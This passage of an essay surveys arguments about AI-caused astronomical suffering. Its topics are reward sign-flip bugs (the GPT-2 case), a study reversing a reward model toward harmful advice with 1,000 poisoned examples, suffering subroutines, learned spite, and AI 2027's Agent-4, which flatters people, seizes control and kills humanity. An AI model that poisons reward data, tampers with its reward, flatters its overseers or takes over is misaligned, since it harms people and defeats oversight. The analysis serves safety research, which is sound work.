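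Let *p* be the probability of a flip, and count the greatest possible suffering as 1. Without the concern, expected suffering is 10⁻⁶. With it, expected suffering is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. The concern therefore increases expected suffering if *p* is greater than one in a million.

This problem arises for people who want less of something that is far rarer than it could be. If the AI's goal is reversed, people who want more of something rare have much less to fear. For example, most futures would contain very few paperclips anyway, so an AI that minimised paperclips instead of maximising them could remove only those few.

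Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and the figure of a millionth is only an illustration. The threshold is the default amount of suffering divided by the amount a flipped AI would cause, and either could be wrong by many orders of magnitude:

| Default suffering, as a share of the maximum | Suffering after a flip, as a share of the maximum | The concern does net harm if a flip is likelier than |
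|---|---|---|
| One billionth | All of it | 1 in a billion |
| One millionth | All of it | 1 in a million |
| One millionth | One thousandth | 1 in 1,000 |
| One thousandth | All of it | 1 in 1,000 |

The calculation also assumes that the concern, when it works, prevents all suffering. If it prevented only half, the threshold in Tomasik's example would fall to about one in two million. The calculation further assumes that flips are harmless in an AI without the concern. But an AI that had learned other human values, such as wanting people to be healthy and free, might also do terrible things if those values flipped. The concern about suffering would then add less harm, and the threshold would be higher.

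The calculation counts only suffering. Someone who believes happiness can make up for suffering would also have to count any happiness a successful AI created. Estimates of how likely a flip is also differ widely, so agreeing on a threshold wouldn't settle the question.

Tomasik suspects that concern about suffering does a lot of good among people who can research questions like this one, but he is less sure that anyone should try to specify it explicitly in an AI's goal.

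### The sign error at OpenAI

A sign flip actually happened in a 2019 project by Ziegler and colleagues. One task was to train GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive, happy way. Labellers chose the happiest of four continuations, and a second model, the reward model, learned from their choices to score new text. The researchers then trained GPT-2 to earn high scores.

Training on such scores alone ruins the writing. In one test, the model ended up producing phrases like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's writing drifted away from the original model's:

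*training score = reward − β × drift*

Here *β* sets the strength of the penalty, and drift is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually have produced incoherent text, presumably because it would also have turned the penalty into a bonus for strange writing. But the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty as well, so the penalty still favoured natural language. In effect, the model trained on this score:

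*training score = −reward − β × drift*

The model learned to write, in fluent English, what the labellers would like least. The labellers had been instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any labeller stop the training.

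Grace's notes on Bostrom, written five years earlier, help explain why this bug was unusual. If you enter the wrong address in a GPS device, it gives you good directions to the wrong place, but if you connect its wires wrongly, it probably won't work. Most bugs are like the faulty wiring, but this one was more like the wrong address, because everything that made GPT-2 fluent still worked.

The error shows that skilled developers can flip a sign by accident, and that the result can be harmful rather than merely broken. It also supports Tomasik's point about precision, because the labellers had a clear rule about what was worst and the model produced exactly that.

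The bug is weaker evidence about what a flip would do in a powerful AI. The output that OpenAI described as "maximally bad" was bad only by the labellers' standards, and the model could only write text. In an online discussion of the bug, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one commenter argued that a flip could lead to the worst outcome only if nearly everything else about the AI was right, including its description of human values. Otherwise, the commenter argued, the AI would just use people as fuel and building material.

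Another commenter expected developers to notice a flipped objective in time. They thought an AI trained from scratch on one would most likely fail to learn at all, and that if it did learn to misbehave, people would switch it off while it was still too weak to stop them. They found a flip more plausible if someone added the goal to an AI that was already very capable, but seriously doubted that developers would build AI that way.

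GPT-2 partly fits that description, however. It had learned to write from a huge amount of text before the labellers taught it what to prefer, and developers still train language models in roughly that order. A flip today could therefore affect a model that was already very capable. The flip would probably still be easy to notice, because training would reward openly bad behaviour, and a model that behaved well to hide the problem would lose reward. If an error occurred after training, developers might have less warning.

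### Reversing a reward model with a thousand examples

A reward model can also come to prefer harm without a sign error in the code. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) started with two advanced reward models that had learned from 26 million comparisons between answers. They trained each on 1,000 more, all about medicine or all about finance, in which the answer labelled as better gave plausible but harmful advice. They then tested the models on pairs of sound and harmful answers in eight fields, including law, sport and home safety.

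Before the extra training, one of the models never preferred a harmful answer. Afterwards, it did so in 86% to 97% of pairs from fields it hadn't trained on. Its score on a standard test of reward models fell only about five points, from nearly 84, so a developer who looked only at the overall score might easily miss the change. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, and it then chose the harmful answer in about 10% of pairs.

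The change was much weaker than a true sign flip, which would have made the model prefer harmful advice as strongly as it had preferred sound advice. Before the harmful training, it scored sound answers 37 points higher on average, but afterward it scored harmful answers only about three points higher. It also still usually preferred the sound answer on broader questions, such as what to do as ruler of the world. The politeness training shrank the gap between scores too.

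These results are reward model scores, and a language model trained on them might not be equally harmful. But developers often download reward models to train other models, so a reversed one could pass its preferences on to several systems. The results also fit DiGiovanni's argument in one respect, because the model could already distinguish harmful advice from sound advice, and a small amount of further training reversed which it preferred.

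### Doubts about the comparison

Tomasik doesn't think it is obvious that near-miss AIs would cause more suffering overall. His curve leaves out every other source of suffering, and an AI with unrelated goals could cause suffering in ways that a near-miss AI would not. A paperclip maximiser might simulate people and animals in unbearable pain to help it plan, and nothing in its goal would give it a reason not to. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have learned enough about human values to avoid the worst agonies, such as torture or being eaten alive.

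A near-miss AI might also create far fewer beings that can feel. If it misunderstood sentience, it could fill galaxies with things that fitted its definition but experienced nothing. Most people would consider that a terrible waste, but nobody there would suffer. An AI that understood sentience correctly and shared human values might create more suffering, because human values aren't entirely kind. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* makes the related argument that aligning AI with current values could make society's neglect of suffering permanent.

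Tomasik also compares near-miss AIs with future generations of humans, whose values may drift away from today's. He finds human drift somewhat less worrying because people's brains are so alike, and basic instincts would probably stop most people from wanting to create as much suffering as physically possible. An AI might lack these instincts. But he points out that human values can also be very harsh, since many religious believers have long considered it just for most of humanity to suffer eternal torture.

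He is still worried mainly because of SignFlip and more realistic errors like it. Such errors could be so devastating that near-miss AIs might be the most dangerous kind even if the errors were very unlikely, though he says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion. MisconfiguredMinds gives much weaker support for the view that near misses are worse than a paperclip maximiser, because the comparison then depends on how many of the AI's creatures can feel, how badly their minds go wrong, and how much suffering a paperclip maximiser would cause in its simulations.

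## The case that vast suffering does not depend on humans being useful

In Tomasik's near-miss scenarios, most of the victims are new minds rather than people who were alive when the AI took power. Many researchers who study s-risks expect the same of astronomical suffering in general. If they are right, the usefulness claim does not apply to most of the victims. An AI with no use for humans could kill them all and still cause astronomical suffering, and so could humans who kept control of their AI.

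This view rests largely on how many minds could exist in the future. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually colonise tens of millions of galaxies. Eight billion people would be a negligible fraction of such a population. Anyone who controlled so much matter could cause an s-risk by letting a tiny share of the minds in it suffer, whatever happened to the people on Earth.

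### What an AI might build after humans are gone

Sotala and Gloor describe three ways a superintelligence could cause suffering on this scale, which they call suffering subroutines, mind crime and flawed realisation.

A subroutine is a program that does one job within a larger system. Sotala and Gloor count worker robots and software agents as suffering subroutines if they can feel pain. A superintelligence would need enormous numbers of robots and agents that avoid damage and learn from mistakes, which pain makes a wide range of animals do. Because evolution arrived at pain, Sotala and Gloor suggest that it might be the simplest solution. If so, an AI that didn't care about suffering would build it into its workers too.

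These workers might feel little happiness to offset their pain. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson has suggested that positive and negative emotions have different functions. Fear makes an animal want to escape, and disgust makes it want to get rid of something. Joy encourages play, which gradually builds skills and friendships. An AI that gave its workers everything they needed for a fixed task might want them to have the quick, specific reactions that fear and disgust produce, but have no reason to include joy.

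Mind crime is Bostrom's term for harm to minds simulated inside a computer. To predict how people would react to an experience, an AI could simulate human beings in enough detail for them to be conscious, put them through it, and destroy them afterwards. It might also simulate the evolution of life on many planets to estimate how often intelligent aliens appear, and every run could recreate the suffering of wild animals. It could also mistreat simulated minds to threaten an opponent who cared about them.

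In a flawed realisation, an AI shares most human values and fills the universe with minds, but a flaw in its goal makes many of them miserable. Tomasik's near misses fall into this category. In the other two categories, the AI's goal need not involve minds at all, and most of the suffering would be incidental in Baumann's sense.

A paperclip maximiser could therefore cause both extinction and an s-risk. It would first kill everyone, for the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give. It would then need workers to build and run probes, mines and factories across millions of galaxies. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that some people worry about an AI enslaving humans for such work, but considers it more plausible that the AI would design other AIs to do it. If pain made these workers even slightly better at their jobs, the maximiser would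 design them to feel it. It might also build planet-sized supercomputers to simulate alien evolution, and later fight any aliens it met.

Although the paperclips themselves would feel nothing, Gloor (2016) points out in *Suffering-focused AI safety* that the suffering in these scenarios comes from what the AI builds along the way. The essay on *The Policy* lists paperclips among the goals that lead to extinction. That may be correct for humans, but it doesn't rule out paperclips as a goal that also leads to s-risk.

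### Goals that are easy to satisfy

Gloor also argues that an AI with a modest goal might cause more suffering than a paperclip maximiser. His example, based on an idea he credits to Carl Shulman, is a "paperclip protector", an AI whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe.

Even after locking the paperclip in a vault, such an AI might keep acquiring resources to make its success more certain, like the AI with perfect survey scores. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay describes an AI that uses a whole galaxy's computing power to raise its confidence from 99.99% to 99.991%. Once the protector has taken a galaxy, it can use all of it for guarding, planning and research, because it has nothing else to make.

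Suppose a round of simulations would use a millionth of an AI's resources. A maximiser could turn those resources into paperclips instead, so it would run the simulations only if it expected the results to increase its final output by more than a millionth. The protector would run them even if they improved the paperclip's chances by only one in a trillion, unless it could use the same resources to protect the paperclip better.

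Simulations use computing power, which still limits how long the simulated minds would suffer. An AI simulates people to learn something, and once it has the answer, it gains nothing by running the same simulation again. Bostrom's AI destroys its simulated humans after the experiment, and SIGMA deletes its 10²⁰ digital minds after testing its plans on them. On this argument, most mind crime would happen early, while the AI still had a lot to learn, and a maximiser would then use its computers for other things.

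Short simulations could still add up to an enormous amount of suffering. If the 10²⁵ minds that one star could support ran at human speed for one second, they would together experience as much time as eight billion people do in 40 million years. Simulations of evolution might also be hard to keep short, because a faithful one would cover hundreds of millions of years of animal life. The AI would need to run many to learn how often intelligence appears.

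The cost argument has less force against suffering subroutines, because an AI would need these workers for as long as it had something to build, repair or defend, whereas it needs a simulation only until it has its answer. A maximiser might need the workers for as long as it kept expanding.

Gloor presents his comparison tentatively. He adds in a footnote that a protector might be easier to bargain with because its goal is so modest. It could agree to make paperclips for a maximiser in return for help with that goal, which would leave it fewer resources for simulations.

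Gloor was thinking partly of reinforcement learning, in which developers train an AI by rewarding it for good results. If an AI's only goal became maximizing its own reward signal, it could take over, set the signal to its maximum and use all its remaining resources to protect it, much like the paperclip protector. When Gloor wrote this, DeepMind's game-playing programs had made reinforcement learning look like a possible route to superintelligence. Developers now use it heavily to train language models, although a model trained with rewards doesn't necessarily have reward as its ultimate goal.

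### Whether digital minds would suffer

These scenarios involve an s-risk only if the minds in them can suffer. DiGiovanni calls the idea that digital minds could suffer philosophically controversial, but according to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, several leading theories of mind allow it. Under functionalism, for example, a mind depends on what its parts do, not what they are made of, so a computer that did the same things as a brain would have the same experiences. The essay adds that even some philosophers who regard consciousness as irreducible, such as David Chalmers, accept that a computer could be conscious in at least some circumstances.

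It also offers a thought experiment in which a computer copies a particular person's brain exactly and controls a robot body with a lifelike face. The robot would behave just as the person would, and would plead convincingly that it was conscious. Anyone who thought this was a facade would need to explain why.

This argument works better for copied humans than for an AI's workers, which might have very little in common with a human brain. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen raises the possibility of digital minds that have conscious experiences but never feel good or bad. Others might have sophisticated agency but no experience at all. An AI could fill a galaxy with either kind and treat them badly without causing any suffering.

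Even if digital minds can suffer, an efficient AI might not need them to. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", which would always feel good, but better when things went well than when they went badly. The difference could guide their behaviour as pain does now. Kaj Sotala gives some medical evidence in the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018). Some people with brain injuries, or on certain painkillers, develop pain asymbolia, which means they still recognise pain but don't mind it.

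If the useful part of pain can be separated from the suffering, an AI could build workers that have only the useful part. Sotala thinks this separation is probably possible but says he has no philosophically rigorous reason for his optimism. Tomasik is less hopeful and suggests that any negative feedback might involve a little suffering. On his view, almost any learning system could suffer, though each might suffer too little to meet Sotala and Gloor's definition of an s-risk, which requires severe suffering.

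An indifferent AI would also not look for painless designs. It would use whichever design worked best, whether or not it involved suffering. Bostrom makes this point about a future economy in which copied human minds do nearly all the work. The most productive minds might be happy, but they might instead be anxious or unhappy. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that his forecast relies on economic pressure happening to favor well-being.

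The replies about digital minds leave two questions open, one about what can suffer and one about engineering, and neither depends on whether the AI needs humans.

### How training could produce spite

An AI might also want others to suffer. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as a terminal preference for frustrating what others want, at least under some conditions. Spite can be directed at everyone, at one group, or only at those who seem to have done something wrong. An AI that punishes cheats only to deter cheating isn't spiteful in this sense, because it would stop if punishment didn't work.

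Macé and colleagues give four ways in which training could favour the failing they describe, though it might seem peculiarly human.

Competition is the most direct way that training could produce spiteful AIs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* describes a tournament in which players occasionally get a chance to deduct 100 points from an opponent's score, without losing any of their own and without the opponent finding out. A player who only wants points has no reason to do this, but one who wants to rank highly always should, and would even give up a few points for the chance. If developers kept only the top-ranked AIs, they could end up selecting for AIs that like to see others lose.

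Spite can also make an agent's threats more credible. Others are more likely to give in if they believe the agent will fight even when fighting hurts it, so training among rival agents could reward a real desire to fight. An AI could also learn spite by imitating people, who often retaliate even when they gain nothing by it.

The fourth possibility is that an AI learns a harmless rule and applies it too widely. Suppose several AIs learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. The threat prevents any betrayal during training, so no AI carries out the punishment and training never corrects it for being too harsh. The first betrayal might come only after the AIs are in use. Macé and colleagues compare this with human vengefulness, which probably arose as a deterrent but has led many belief systems to condemn sinners to eternal torment.

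A spiteful AI would also be more willing to go to war. Suppose a war would destroy ten units of resources on each side. An ordinary agent counts this as a loss of ten. An agent that values each unit its enemy loses as half a unit gained counts it as a loss of five, so it might fight when an ordinary agent would settle.

It is unclear how likely any of this is. Macé and colleagues say that a general wish to inflict great harm on everyone is rare even in humans, and they list how far ordinary training encourages spite as an open question. Much of today's training consists of tasks with no opponent to harm, such as writing code. Some trained models have behaved with hostility, but this doesn't establish that they value harm for its own sake.

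### Cruel rulers with obedient AI

Some humans value harm for its own sake, and one of them might control a powerful AI. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on people with very high levels of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, and argues that such people often rise to power. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler ordered that men who had plotted to kill him be filmed as they were executed, and he watched the film repeatedly.

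Making an AI obedient does not prevent vast suffering. Developers usually want an AI that does what its operators intend, and such an AI would help a sadistic operator torment people. Earlier tyrants needed soldiers, guards and officials, any of whom might refuse or rebel, and they eventually died. An obedient AI would remove both limits. Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an aligned AI and the technology to copy his mind into a computer, which could make him immortal. Nobody would be left to restrain him. An AI that refused his orders could protect his victims, but it would no longer be simply obedient.

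The ruler wouldn't be limited to living victims either. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a future society might keep criminals alive indefinitely in order to go on punishing them. It might also run games full of sentient characters who exist only for players to hurt. Players of today's games often kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, so the victims could greatly outnumber the players.

Dividing power equally might not prevent this. Gloor imagines an AI whose creators tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what they do there. If one person in a million used theirs to torture others, there would be about 8,000 such places.

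Althaus and Baumann acknowledge weaknesses in the historical evidence. Historians may be quicker to notice cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extremist ideology may explain more of that harm than personality does. Ideology and personality are also hard to separate, because people with these traits are more likely to adopt violent ideologies.

### Whether a human takeover would be worse

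In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He expects AIs to have better values than the average person, because developers reward them for kindness and can monitor them closely, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty.

However, an AI should be compared with a human who would actually seize power. If an AI took over, its training would have gone badly wrong, but Davidson thinks the main failure might be that it doesn't accept human control, and its other values could still be fairly good. A human who took over would probably be unusually narcissistic or ruthless, and might be sadistic or vengeful. Davidson associates s-risks with these motives and says an AI with alien values wouldn't have them.

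That covers only deliberate cruelty. An AI with alien values could still build workers that suffer or run painful simulations, so Davidson's comparison is incomplete for s-risks. He also notes that future AIs may spend much more of their training on automated tasks, which reward getting things done rather than being kind. He thinks such AIs may waste large parts of the future but would still create a great deal that humans value. If the arguments above are right, they might also create a great deal of suffering.

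One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought Davidson was right only if alignment turns out to be easy, because if it is hard, an AI that took over would probably have much worse values than he assumes. Another argued that an AI would be far more likely than a human to cause human extinction, since almost no competent human wants everyone dead.

A third replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler spared his inner circle partly because he needed their cooperation. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The second commenter answered that most human desires, beyond physical needs, are about other people. Whether a ruler wants love or wants everyone to cower in fear, he needs other people to exist. The third expected AIs to make equally satisfying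 companions, so even this reason for keeping people could disappear.

The ruler who wants people to cower partly supports the usefulness claim, because he keeps humans alive for a purpose and they suffer for it. But the purpose is his, not the AI's, and the AI has no use for humans except in following his orders. Another commenter pointed out that extinction could be preferable to living under such a ruler.

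Davidson gives one reason for hope. Many people with dark traits mistreat others to get ahead, and someone who already ruled the world, with amazing technology and as much wealth as they liked, would have much less to gain from doing so. A participant in a 2026 online discussion similarly argued that the economic reason for servitude disappears once machines do everything better than people. They imagined a merely selfish ruler giving everyone a life of luxury and altering people's minds to make them grateful for it.

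Another participant answered that the problem isn't economic, because powerful people want to feel superior to others. Kings had no material need for their subjects to call them "Your Majesty". The participant had also heard that the powerful would set aside pleasant reserves for everyone else, since human nature includes at least a little altruism. They replied that it includes other urges too, and that some of the powerless would end up under less kind rulers. Christiano's argument about slight care has the same weakness.

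Wealth is even less likely to change a fanatic's mind. Someone who believes sinners deserve endless punishment doesn't expect to profit from it, and an obedient AI could make the punishment possible.

### AI that shares the values people have now

Suffering on this scale might not require a tyrant or a fault in the AI. In *The moral blind spot in AI governance* (July 2026), Jon Leighton and David Veldran divide the risks into human misuse, uncontrolled AI with the wrong values, and uncontrolled AI that faithfully follows flawed human values. They think discussions of AI safety have largely overlooked the third. They write that aligning AI with today's values "would not amount to genuine moral alignment".

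Their examples include an AI that expands factory farming, spreads wild animals to new places, or creates digital minds that suffer as a by-product of something people want. An AI might also reproduce human lives as they are now, including those full of severe and chronic pain. In each case the AI does what people value, and they might be content with the result. An AI that cared only about humans could also look after them very well while its own subroutines suffered.

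Sotala and Gloor give a historical example of values that excuse suffering. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they feared the drugs would cause improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that had learned its values from that society and never updated them might have gone on withholding pain relief long after people had changed their minds.

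Even a goal that counts suffering as bad could lead to vast suffering. Bostrom once suggested that every second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. If an AI whose goal was to maximise happiness took this literally, it would calculate that pausing for one day to design painless robots would lose almost nine billion billion lives. It might use robots that suffered instead. Gloor thinks such an AI could perhaps avoid most of the suffering by giving up at most about 15% of the happy lives it would otherwise create, but only if it were willing to compromise with those who care more about suffering.

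Leighton and Veldran also list the opposite danger, an AI that kills all sentient beings because it cares about their suffering. The usefulness claim does not account for this case.

A more optimistic view is that people cause most suffering because it is convenient. Ben West, whom Sotala and Gloor cite, describes humans as "not evil, just lazy". On this view, people might give up factory farming if growing meat from cells became cheaper, just as machines have reduced the demand for forced labour. West accepts that efficiency could also increase suffering, for example if the easiest way to make a good game was to fill it with characters who could feel.

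Humans also have some sympathy for their victims. Sotala points out in the Future of Life Institute interview that many people campaign against factory farming even while it continues. An AI with human values might share this sympathy and act on it more consistently than humans do, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have none.

Shulman makes a related argument about civilisations that use part of their resources to produce as much pleasure or as much suffering as possible. If both take the same energy to produce, even a slight preference for kindness could lead to more pleasure than suffering overall. But that could still be one of the mixed futures that writers on the subject generally count as s-risks.

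## Whether a goal about humans would keep real humans alive

The essay on *The Policy* assumes that an AI with a goal about people would keep people alive to satisfy it. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could nearly always satisfy such a goal better with something other than a human. Both sides could agree that training will give an AI a goal partly about people and still disagree about whether any people would survive.

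### Proxies that lose touch with people

An online forum post, *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, asks whether the future would tend towards utopia or dystopia if humanity avoided extinction. One commenter expected developers to come close to aligning an AI, which would then take charge of everything and create "large amounts of suffering", but another doubted this.

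The sceptic thought that attempts at alignment typically fail in one of two ways, both of which would usually leave a universe without people. First, the AI may optimise a proxy. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an AI for doing what they asked. If the AI can switch on the reward signal itself, it no longer needs the button or the person. The sceptic expected most proxies to stop depending on people in this way, because a "person" is complicated to specify and nothing ties the proxy firmly to one. Second, training may produce a "daemon", an optimiser that forms inside the system and has its own goals, which the sceptic expected to be completely alien.

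The pessimist replied that this didn't address the original claim, which was about what happens if people survive. The pessimist thought full alignment was very hard to hit exactly, and that near it were many cases of "almost-alignment", in which enough goes right to keep people alive but they are "locked out of some important aspect of human value". People value many things, and missing one or two might make life bad. An example would be Yudkowsky and Soares's AI that has every human value except a taste for novelty and repeats the same "best" day forever.

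The sceptic's answer used Bayes' theorem. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is aligned, in which case people certainly survive, and let *s* be the chance that people survive if it isn't. Then the chance that the AI is misaligned, given that people have survived, is

*P*(misaligned | people survive) = (1 − *a*)*s* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*)

The sceptic thought that *s* was far below 1 and that *a* was "not that low", so most survivors would be living with an aligned AI. Neither commenter gave figures, but a few invented ones show how much the answer depends on them:

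| Chance that the AI is aligned | Chance that people survive a misaligned AI | Chance that the AI is misaligned, if people survive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 50% | 67% |
| 1% | 5% | 83% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 33% |

In the end, the pessimist traced the disagreement to these inputs. They considered full alignment extremely unlikely, and saw many ways an AI could be misaligned without killing everyone.

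Greenblatt's estimates would help the pessimist. He gives a 75% chance that some people survive a takeover by misaligned AIs. If every misaligned AI took over and the chance of alignment was below about 43%, any survivors would probably be living under a misaligned AI. But Greenblatt attributes most of this survival to slight care for humans or to trade, and he doesn't say that the survivors would generally be miserable. The pessimist also needs their lives to be bad enough to count as suffering. Someone who lacks novelty, or any say over the future, may be bored or powerless without being in torment.

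Another commenter thought that most dystopias would lead to extinction fairly quickly, because a ruthless struggle for power would eliminate humans as a burden. Humans would survive only if the AIs were under some constraint against human extinction, perhaps an incomplete or broken one. The commenter saw little point in reasoning about survivors' lives before guessing what that constraint might be. A rule against killing anyone would protect everyone now alive, but an AI might satisfy a rule against letting the species die out by keeping a few hundred people in a sealed habitat, or perhaps by storing frozen embryos.

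The sceptic's argument is strongest when the AI's goal attaches to the end of the chain of events that developers use to measure success. In the button example, a person is satisfied, presses the button, and a computer records the press. An AI could want any of these things:

| What the AI wants | An easy way to get it | Whether it needs people |
|---|---|---|
| A high number in a computer's memory | Write the number there | No |
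| A pressed button | Build a machine that presses it | No |
| A person pressing the button | Make something that fits its idea of a person | Only if its idea of a person is strict |
| The satisfaction of the people now alive | Please them, or alter them until they are pleased | Yes |

Only the last goal clearly protects anyone alive today, and even then the AI might change them into something they wouldn't recognise. The two commenters disagree most directly about the third row. The pessimist's scenario requires an AI that gets the idea of a person almost entirely right but gets something else about human values wrong.

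### Imitations of humanity

Soares expects that an AI that cared about humanity at all would prefer an optimised imitation of humanity. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives a concrete example. The scenario follows a fictional American company whose AIs become superhuman, and has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using an AI called Agent-4 despite signs that it is misaligned.

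The scenario also explains how Agent-4 got its goals. Developers first train a model to predict text, which gives it a fairly good grasp of human concepts, and then to behave as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Next they train it on long, difficult tasks, and it learns that acquiring information, accumulating resources, and impressing and flattering people are useful for almost any task. At first, the model works out each time that doing these things will make it a better assistant. That reasoning uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it. The habits remain, and the model now does these things for their own sake.

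By the end of its training, Agent-4 mainly wants to keep doing AI research and to grow in knowledge and influence. It cares about what humans want roughly as much as most humans care about what insects want. A later system that inherits its goals runs a booming robot economy until people get in the way of its factories. In 2030 it kills them all, and its robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for "future study or revival".

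Laboratories and datacentres then cover the Earth. In some office-like buildings, bioengineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves" spend all day reading reports on events and "excitedly approving of everything". Their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

Humans therefore have two roles in *AI 2027*. They are an obstacle to the factories, and something like them counts toward the AI's goal, but the second role doesn't save them. If the usefulness claim is that an AI with a goal about people will keep people alive, the scenario is a counterexample.

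It also counts as human extinction under most definitions, including Greenblatt's, which treats unwanted copying into a computer as death. Someone who believes that a running copy of a brain is the same person might say that the victims could survive, but only if the AI ran the copies. A scan in storage experiences nothing. If the AI revived the scans to study them, the victims could both survive and suffer.

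The creatures in the offices are a harder case. They are derived from humans, but few people would say that wolves had survived if only corgis were left. The creatures seem to be enjoying themselves. Because the AI's goal is approval, it has a reason to keep them happy if happy creatures approve more readily. It would lose that reason if it could breed creatures that showed delight whatever they felt. Nothing in the story suggests that there are enough of them for their suffering to be an s-risk.

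Commenters in the forum discussion also considered whether an AI's substitutes for humans would feel anything. One guessed that beings whose welfare matters don't arise unless someone aims to make them, or trains them with incentives much closer to those of evolution. Another pointed out that AIs competing for resources would face such incentives. The first replied that these incentives would come too late, and argued that an AI that can already reason its way to self-preservation gains nothing obvious from pleasure or pain, and has no use for showing emotion once humans are gone. This doubt is reasonable for software that evolves in competition with other software, but it doesn't apply to the office workers in *AI 2027*, because their whole job is to show emotion and they have something like human brains.

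Soares's imitation is even less clearly defined, because he doesn't specify what the AI would build. He wouldn't count it as human survival. Someone who values all thinking and feeling beings, whatever their ancestry, might call it a continuation of humanity if the imitations led good lives, but could call it an s-risk if enough of them suffered.

| Scenario | People now alive | Humanity | Who might suffer afterwards |
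|---|---|---|---|
| The sceptic's AI that switches on its own reward signal | Dead | Extinct | Nobody, unless the AI's workers or simulations can |
| The race ending of *AI 2027* | Dead, with brain scans in storage | Extinct, unless a revived scan counts as a human | The office creatures, or any scans the AI runs |
| Soares's optimised imitation | Dead | Extinct by Soares's standard | The imitations, if they can feel |
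| The pessimist's almost-aligned AI | Alive | Survives | People locked out of something they need |

### The argument from simplicity

The online post about whether AI might inflict extreme suffering on people now alive also discusses a more general reason to expect extinction. A goal that involves keeping humans, or simulating their minds, seems far more complicated than a goal of filling the universe with paperclips. If simpler goals are more likely, an AI is very unlikely to end up with a goal about humans.

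The Solomonoff prior, a formal version of Occam's razor, is one way to put numbers on this. It measures the complexity of a hypothesis by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A hypothesis that needs *n* bits gets a starting probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the probability. The post's working assumption is that a scenario with simulated human minds needs more than 200 bits, which it says is probably an underestimate. On that assumption, the starting probability is below 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

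A probability that small can keep the expected suffering low even when the stakes are astronomical. The post cites Bostrom's estimate that the far future could contain 10⁵⁸ simulated centuries of human life, or 10⁶⁰ years. If the chance of an AI making all those years miserable were 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, the expected suffering would be about 0.6 years for one person.

The same calculation would also count against a goal about paperclips. Two hundred bits can store only 25 letters of ordinary text, and describing a paperclip from scratch would probably take more than that too. The relative likelihood of the two goals therefore depends on how much longer the description of the goal about humans is. If it needs ten more bits, that goal starts out about a thousand times less likely, and with 200 more, over 10⁶⁰ times less likely. There are also many different goals that involve humans, and their probabilities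 add up.

The length of a description also depends on the language used. A model that has learned from a great deal of human writing doesn't have to build the concept of a person from nothing. *AI 2027* supposes that the part of a trained model that recognises a sandwich does much the same job as the equivalent part of a human brain. If a model has a similar concept of a person, describing a goal that uses it may take only a few bits more than describing a goal about something else. This also weakens the sceptic's argument in the forum, since "person" might not be complicated for such an AI. But an AI can understand what a person is and still have a goal that doesn't refer to people.

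The post replies more directly that training doesn't draw goals at random. When AI systems fail today, they typically pursue proxies that correlated with success in training, and much of that training involves people. A commenter added that developers will try to give powerful AIs goals that very likely involve humans somehow. *Labs lack the tools to course-correct* (Rogero, 2025) quotes a similar point from the philosopher Will MacAskill, who says "Most directions I can fire a gun don't hit the target", but that we can't infer much from that about the chance that someone who is aiming will hit it. As the title indicates, Rogero doubts that AI companies have the tools to correct their aim.

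This reply implies that goals about humans are much more likely than the simplicity calculation suggests, because a failed attempt to give an AI human goals would still tend to produce goals close to them. It doesn't establish that such goals would keep people alive. The poster asked the commenter how often a failed attempt would produce a world with conscious humans, and how often one full of "molecular smiley faces".

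A goal about human minds in general might not protect the people now alive. According to the post, an AI that wanted generic human-like minds would be unlikely to recreate any particular person by coincidence, because there are so many possible minds. Living people would have the advantage of already existing. An AI that couldn't yet make substitutes might have to use living people, according to the March 2026 post on weaker AIs.

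### Models that pursue a task or a score

If training doesn't produce goals at random, trained models should provide some evidence about which goals it produces. In many of their failures, the model pursues a task or a score, and people are incidental to that goal.

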